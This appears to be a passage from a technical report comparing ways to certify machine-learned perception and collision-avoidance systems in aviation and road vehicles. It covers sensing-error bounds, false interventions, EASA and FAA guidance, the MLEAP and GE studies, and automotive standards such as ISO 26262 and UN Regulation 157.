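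TCAS II was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, though the difference was small compared with ACAS Xa's overall gain. In encounters with an unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to give a preliminary warning at least 5 seconds before an instruction, compared with 71 times for TCAS II.

TCAS II issued an instruction in 97% of very close encounters and ACAS Xa in only 85%. The encounters without an instruction all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from the missing instructions. A rule requiring an instruction in every very close encounter would have favored TCAS II, even though its overall collision risk was higher.

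Pilots who receive fewer needless instructions may also be more willing to follow the rest, but the simulations leave out any such benefit because they fixed in advance whether each pilot would obey. EASA regards ACAS Xa as equivalent to the current version of TCAS II for European operations.

### False braking and following distances

A car that brakes for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash behind it. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². A driver 45 metres behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². That driver would need a gap of 53 metres to avoid a collision, and so hits the car at about 38 km/h. Under RSS the following driver is to blame for keeping too short a gap, so a proof that the front car is never to blame for an accident would not rule out this crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues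 deal with nonexistent hazards ("ghosts") separately, through their target for perception mistakes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes two false-activation tests. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other. The system must add less than 0.25 g of braking in both. At 0.25 g, the driver in the example would have ample room to stop.

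The tests can catch a system that reliably mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but they cannot show that false braking is rare. A car that braked falsely once in 10,000 kilometres would probably pass a few short runs. A million such cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would brake falsely 1.5 million times a year.

Conservative assumptions about the car in front also reduce road capacity, because they require longer gaps. The figures below use the RSS formula to estimate how many cars one lane could carry at 108 km/h if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

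| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 4,150 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 6 | 64 m | 1,570 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Same, but the front car may be 3 m/s slower and 8 m closer than measured | 102 m | 1,010 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², no limit on the front car | 139 m | 750 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, and only the first row allows that many. The allowance for sensing error in the fourth row reduces capacity by 18%, while the choice of braking assumptions changes it by a factor of more than five. Real traffic would not match these figures exactly, because cars merge, change lanes and travel at different speeds.

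Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. If a car enters the middle of an 83-metre gap, the car behind is left with about 39 metres. The RSS rule then requires the car behind to brake at 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again, which would slow it by about 5 m/s. The cars following it have to react to this braking even if the driver who cut in never slows down.

### Missed hazards against false interventions

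A wider bound makes a run-time monitor less likely to miss a hazard but more likely to intervene without need. Let h be the number of real hazards per hour and m the share that the monitor misses. Let f be the number of false interventions per hour and r the chance that one of them causes an accident. If every missed hazard leads to an accident, then

accidents per hour = h × m + f × r

A larger sensing-error bound reduces m and increases f. In aviation, r is above zero partly because a crew that abandons an approach must climb away near the ground, often in poor weather, and then fly the approach again.

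For example, the monitor on the taxiing aircraft, with a bound of ē, takes over when the estimated distance from the centreline reaches 6 − ē metres. Suppose that in normal service the aircraft's position varies around the line with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the sensing error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and both are Gaussian. The monitor checks one independent estimate per second. Suppose also that real excursions occur once in 1,000 hours and that one false intervention in a million causes an accident.

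| Error bound | Share of real excursions missed | False interventions per hour | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 in 44 | 0.03 | 23 |
| 2 m | 1 in 32,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 m | 1 in 1 billion | 26 | 26 |
| 4 m | practically none | 265 | 265 |

Widening the bound from 1 metre to 2 makes the aircraft much safer. At 3 metres, the monitor misses almost no hazards, but the aircraft has slightly more accidents than at 1 metre, nearly all of them caused by the monitor's interventions. The inputs are invented, and a smaller r would favour a wider bound. But once a bound covers almost every real error, widening it further prevents hardly any missed hazards and causes more false interventions.

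The table's figures also hold only if the monitor stays on. Operators facing 26 interventions an hour would surely disable it, and then every real excursion would go unchecked. At one excursion per 1,000 hours, that would mean 1,000 accidents per million hours.

A better sensor can reduce both kinds of mistake. If the standard deviation of the sensing error fell to 0.25 metres, a 1-metre bound would miss 1 excursion in 32,000, the same rate as the 2-metre bound in the table. False interventions would fall from 1.2 an hour to about one every 225 hours.

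### Restricting speed, weather or location

Defenders of loose bounds can reply that a bound too wide for one operation may be acceptable at lower speed, in clear weather or on a wider runway. WAAS already works this way, since a crew that loses LPV-200 can often still fly an ordinary LPV approach. In Mexico City this option adds about 10 percentage points of availability, but the crew must see the runway by 250 feet instead of 200. If the cloud base lies between those heights, they may have to divert.

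Speed restrictions lengthen taxi times. If the taxiing aircraft slows from 5 metres per second to 2.5, it drifts 1.25 metres instead of 2.5 while the monitor reacts. It still drifts 1.5 metres during the turn, because it follows the same curve. The monitor can therefore tolerate 1.25 metres more sensing error without intervening any earlier, but a 2-kilometre taxi route takes more than 13 minutes instead of less than 7. Slowing down further brings smaller gains, and even at walking pace the aircraft drifts 1.5 metres while turning back.

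Driving more slowly can recover some of the road capacity lost to cautious assumptions. Slowing from 30 to 15 metres per second cuts the RSS gap from 83 metres to 28, if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8. A lane could then carry about 1,640 cars an hour, a third more than at the higher speed, though every journey would take twice as long.

Suppressing activations in some locations can remove protection where pilots need it. Hook and colleagues tested the light-aircraft software on 2,318 flight segments, with and without suppression zones over runways. The zones cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but inside them the system would not respond to a real threat. Enlarging the zones, as the researchers suggest, would further reduce nuisance activations but leave more of the approach unprotected.

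Weather restrictions have a similar drawback. A camera system approved only for clear daylight can't be used in fog or darkness, when a crew would most like help. Conditions can also change during a journey, so the vehicle needs a safe way to continue or stop without the system. An aircraft on approach, for example, needs enough fuel to climb away, try again and possibly fly to another airport.

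## What aviation and road-vehicle authorities accept as evidence

A worst-case bound is only part of the evidence an authority considers when it approves an aircraft, a car or a system inside one. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets certain objectives, and usually proposes how to show it. An authority can therefore accept a bound even if no rule mentions one, or reject a mathematically correct bound because it doubts an assumption.

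### EASA's learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's adaptation of conventional software assurance to the trained parts of a system. It covers how engineers collect the data, train the model, and verify it both before and after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or acts under their oversight (Level 2). EASA says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but can apply it to individual certification projects.

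The objectives include three properties that are easy to confuse with a sensing-error bound. Generalisation means that a network performs about as well on new data as it did in development, and the concept paper asks applicants to quantify this. Stability concerns ordinary inputs, and robustness concerns adverse ones such as glare or a dirty lens. Engineers often write stability as

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

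where x and x′ are two inputs and f is the network. This limits only how much the estimate can vary, so the applicant still has to bound the network's ordinary error separately.

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026. In September AVweb reported that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

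Those levels and techniques don't cover controllers that fly with little or no human supervision, which EASA calls Level 3, or controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which commands earn the highest reward. EASA (2026) added both to Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June, and took comments until 12 August.

The industry standard meant to support such rules is also unfinished. The European body EUROCAE and the US-based body SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so manufacturers of controllers trained this way will probably wait longer for detailed guidance.

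In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects, including robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment. It suggested asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified generalisation and robustness. EASA did not ask for a worst-case proof in the paper. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes applicants should use to meet its objectives.

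An applicant who offers a proof may also have to justify the program that produced it. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but should be qualified in proportion to the risk if people rely on that output unchecked. The same reasoning would favour verification tools whose proofs a separate program can check, as Ladner and colleagues suggest.

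Until general rules exist, authorities can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a product with features that the existing rules don't cover. EASA has issued one for machine learning that prescribes EASA's Level 1 guidance. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes a similar approach, because the CAA considers two general safety paragraphs for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems.

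### What MLEAP found about the available methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods could meet the agency's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air-traffic instructions, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables.

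Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP* (2024), report that generalisation bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. A textbook bound, which need not be one that they tested, shows how this happens. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ error rate in training + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where b is the number of bits needed to store the network and n is the number of independent training examples. With a million examples and 32 bits per parameter, the last term is about 0.11 for a network of 1,000 parameters. For 138 million parameters, the size of the largest network in the verification competition, it is about 39. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the second result says nothing about the network.

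Even a tight bound of this kind limits only an average. Belkacem and colleagues ask what 95% accuracy means without knowing how the errors in the other 5% are distributed.

The project found that engineers can mostly verify robustness only locally, meaning near chosen inputs, although some systems with few inputs allow a global check. Belkacem and colleagues also rated how suitable three kinds of method were likely to be, including empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement.

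| Task | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained network | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistics |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large networks | Need human intervention | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

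MLEAP considers statistical methods unsuitable for reachability analysis, which requires strong guarantees. This counts against the approach of Geng and colleagues, who use a statistical error bound in a formal reachability calculation. But MLEAP also recommends combining methods, and theirs is an obvious combination when the perception network is too large to analyse formally.

None of the tools the project tried could directly measure whether a dataset was complete and representative, and experts had to interpret all the results. This weakens any bound that depends on test data, because engineers cannot easily show that the data cover the whole operational design domain.

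### The GE runway-alignment study

The July 2026 study by Paul and colleagues, most of whom work at GE Aerospace, is a trial of what an argument at assurance level A might contain. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and the researchers chose it over three other candidates partly because a suitable network already existed and they could publish the results.

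The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a trained network. The filter is supposed to block images unlike the training data, and the network estimates position and heading from the rest. A flight management system compares the three units' estimates and sends a correction to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in one version, and the other has no human supervision.

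Earlier researchers trained the network on simulated images from the same airport and aircraft model that Katz, Corso and colleagues used. They reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels by averaging the 16 brightest pixels in every block of 256, then adjusted the image to a fixed average brightness. They used 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally among four conditions. The table shows the mean squared error on test images.

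| Test condition | Network trained only on that condition | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all four conditions. It has much smaller errors at night than the networks trained without night images, whose errors reached 103, and it also does better at night than the network trained only on night images. But its night error is still four to six times its error in the other conditions.

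These averages are the study's only numerical evidence about sensing error, and they imply a very weak bound. Suppose each figure adds the squared position error in metres to the squared heading error in degrees. By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, the share of night test images with a position error of t metres or more is then at most

15.7 / t²

For t = 10 metres, this is about 16%. To bring the share down to one in a billion, t would have to be about 125 kilometres. The actual errors must be far smaller than that, but the study does not report the largest error or how the errors are distributed.

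Full error records would provide only limited evidence. If all 26,396 test images were independent and no error exceeded a chosen limit, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that errors would exceed that limit on fewer than about 1 in 8,800 images. They would also have to show that the simulated images represent real ones. Every image came from a camera on the right wing, so the results provide no direct evidence for the nose and left-wing cameras.

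### Failure conditions and requirements

Paul and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of six failure conditions, two at each of three levels, and class all six as catastrophic. The complete system can lose lateral steering or steer incorrectly. At the level of the combined perception units, all the units can stop providing corrections, or their combined output can be dangerously misleading. Within one unit, the network can give a wrong estimate when its input contains noise or distortion that was missing from its training. A recalibrated sensor can also change the images enough for the filter to block them, so the network produces no output.

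Stricter filtering alone cannot make the system safe, because blocking more images would make misleading estimates rarer but leave the aircraft without an estimate more often. A crew that loses satellite guidance on approach can usually climb away, but this aircraft is already rolling along the runway and still has to be steered.

The study then writes four requirements:

- The perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's.
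- The network must compute that angle when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data must include every known non-adversarial variation in the input that could affect the output under foreseeable conditions.
- The flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

None of these four requirements limits the sensing error. The first two require an angle but set no accuracy for it, and none requires the perception unit to compute distance from the centreline, although the controller needs it. The third applies to the data instead of the output. Paul and colleagues call it a notional requirement and leave its quality outside the study.

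The fourth contains the only number, but it doesn't specify how large a difference counts as disagreement. The number's effect also depends on the length of a cycle. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 40 metres per second with its nose 1 degree off the runway's direction. It drifts 0.7 metres sideways in ten cycles if each lasts a tenth of a second, and 7 metres if each lasts one second. If two or three units make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the system announces no failure. Where no human supervises, announcing a failure is useful only if another function then steers the aircraft.

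### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have three properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
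- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The manufacturer must support the premises behind each property with evidence. For intent, the premises concern the requirements and whether the training data suit the expected conditions. For correctness, they concern training and testing. They require engineers to test the network on data its developers have not used. Engineers test it after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

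A worst-case bound would fit under correctness. If a requirement limited the position error to less than 3 metres, a proof could show that the network meets it for a defined set of images. A reachability calculation could justify that limit by showing that the aircraft stays on the runway despite errors of that size. The study allows this kind of evidence because it prescribes no particular tool or procedure, but it provides neither the proof nor the reachability calculation.

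Innocuity is harder to show because nobody can match each part of a network to a requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the manufacturer to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then assign each one to a requirement on the network's software or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and every requirement is effective, no part of the network can cause such an outcome.

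The argument depends heavily on that list, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove complete. They expect the range of foreseeable conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so the network may always meet a normal image that it misreads. The sceptics make much the same point about cameras. Paul and colleagues do not rule out approval, but they move part of the burden to downstream equipment, as supporters of run-time monitors would.

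The study leaves open how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for a conventional sensor, how to define an unusual image precisely enough to design the filter, and how to test whether a large dataset is representative. It therefore provides a structure for a level A argument but not enough evidence to complete one.

### Standards and regulations for cars

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles, while ISO 21448 covers the limitations of systems that are working correctly. For safety-related software units at integrity levels C and D, the two most demanding, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification but does not require it. Such a proof can show that a program performs a neural network's calculations correctly, but not that the network interprets the scene correctly, which ISO 21448 mainly covers.

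ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and gather evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. They set and justify the acceptable level themselves. A sensing-error bound can help with known scenarios, for instance by showing how much fog a braking system can tolerate, but the standard does not require one.

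ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, management of its data, and an assurance argument. Like the Overarching Properties, it allows that argument to combine evidence from proofs, tests and monitoring. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard.

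United Nations Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it, and it covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It specifies dangerous situations that the car must survive. For example, if a slower vehicle cuts in at a constant speed, after its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

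where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay followed by braking at 6 m/s².

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 24 km/h cuts in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The car is closing at 10 metres per second, so it must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it uses 6.3 metres of that gap slowing to the other vehicle's speed. The other 5.6 metres allow about 0.56 seconds for perception and for the brakes to respond. An engineer could use this as a safety margin and calculate whether the worst permitted sensing error fits within it.

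The regulation does not require that calculation. The manufacturer has to document its safety analysis, and the authority audits it and tests the car on the track and on the road. Broader UN rules, drafted for automated driving systems in general, also rely on a safety case, tests and monitoring in service.

### How a bound enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Because most of these documents set objectives without prescribing how to meet them, a manufacturer can cite a sensing-error bound wherever it helps support the argument.

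Suppose an aircraft is allowed at most one catastrophic steering failure in a billion hours. The manufacturer proves that no sequence of sensing errors within 3 metres and 5 degrees causes an accident. It then shows that errors exceed those limits in at most one hour in a million, and that an independent monitor misses at most one in a thousand of these cases. Together these claims meet the target. Supporting the claim about error rates takes about 3 million hours in which no error exceeds the limits, and supporting the claim about the monitor takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. Testing the complete system directly would take 3 billion hours.

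The saving depends on the monitor being independent of the errors it is meant to catch. The authority will also want to know whether the 3 million hours are representative of conditions in service, whether the vehicle model is accurate, and who checked the proof. A manufacturer that cites the bound must defend these assumptions for as long as the aircraft flies.

### The FAA's approach, EASA's approach and the four views

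EASA is writing a general framework for AI before connecting it to existing aviation rules. The agency says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would classify systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. An applicant would therefore present a sensing-error bound as evidence for one of EASA's AI objectives.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which Paul and colleagues cite, favours existing standards where they are appropriate. In their study, ordinary hardware and software can follow those standards, while the network is assessed through the Overarching Properties. A worst-case sensing-error bound would then support one premise in an argument written for that product. This approach gives applicants more freedom, but they have to persuade the authority that the argument is sound.

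The two approaches overlap. The GE study uses EASA's levels of autonomy, and both authorities demand stronger evidence for more serious failures. The table compares the documents with the four views on what can be certified: worst-case proof, statistical bounds, run-time monitors, and scepticism about any bound on camera and lidar errors.

| Document | Status | Role of worst-case proof | Closest views |
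|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI framework | Proposed rules and guidance | Permitted, with the method left open | Proof, statistics and monitoring |
| MLEAP | Research for EASA | Suitable for reachability, mostly local for large networks | Proof combined with statistics |
| GE study | Research, not FAA policy | Permitted as evidence for a premise | Monitoring, with much of the sceptics' argument |
| ISO 26262 | Published standard | Recommended for software at levels C and D | Proof and monitoring |
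| ISO 21448 | Published standard | Permitted | Statistics, with allowance for unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Permitted | Proof, statistics and monitoring |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where adopted | Not required | Tests of specified situations, with a driver as backup |

None of these documents fully matches the strictest form of scepticism. They all call for the manufacturer to define where and how the system will operate, while allowing that it will meet surprises there. EASA's emphasis on monitoring for changed data after approval answers part of the sceptics' case, since it doesn't assume that an image model will stay correct.

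### What an approval establishes

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The system uses cameras, radar and lidar, and the driver must take over when prompted. An authority can therefore approve automated driving without a rule requiring a worst-case error bound for each sensor. But the approval covers the whole system under limited conditions and does not certify that a camera network's error stays below a particular figure.

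Traffic detection is a likely early use of learned systems in aviation because it can help a pilot without steering the aircraft. Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne have developed PilotEye, which searches camera images for other aircraft and displays them to the crew. Even if certified, an advisory system like this would be a weak precedent for a level A controller, because a pilot who receives no warning can still look out of the window. In the unsupervised version of the GE system, a wrong estimate of the centreline can steer the aircraft off the runway.
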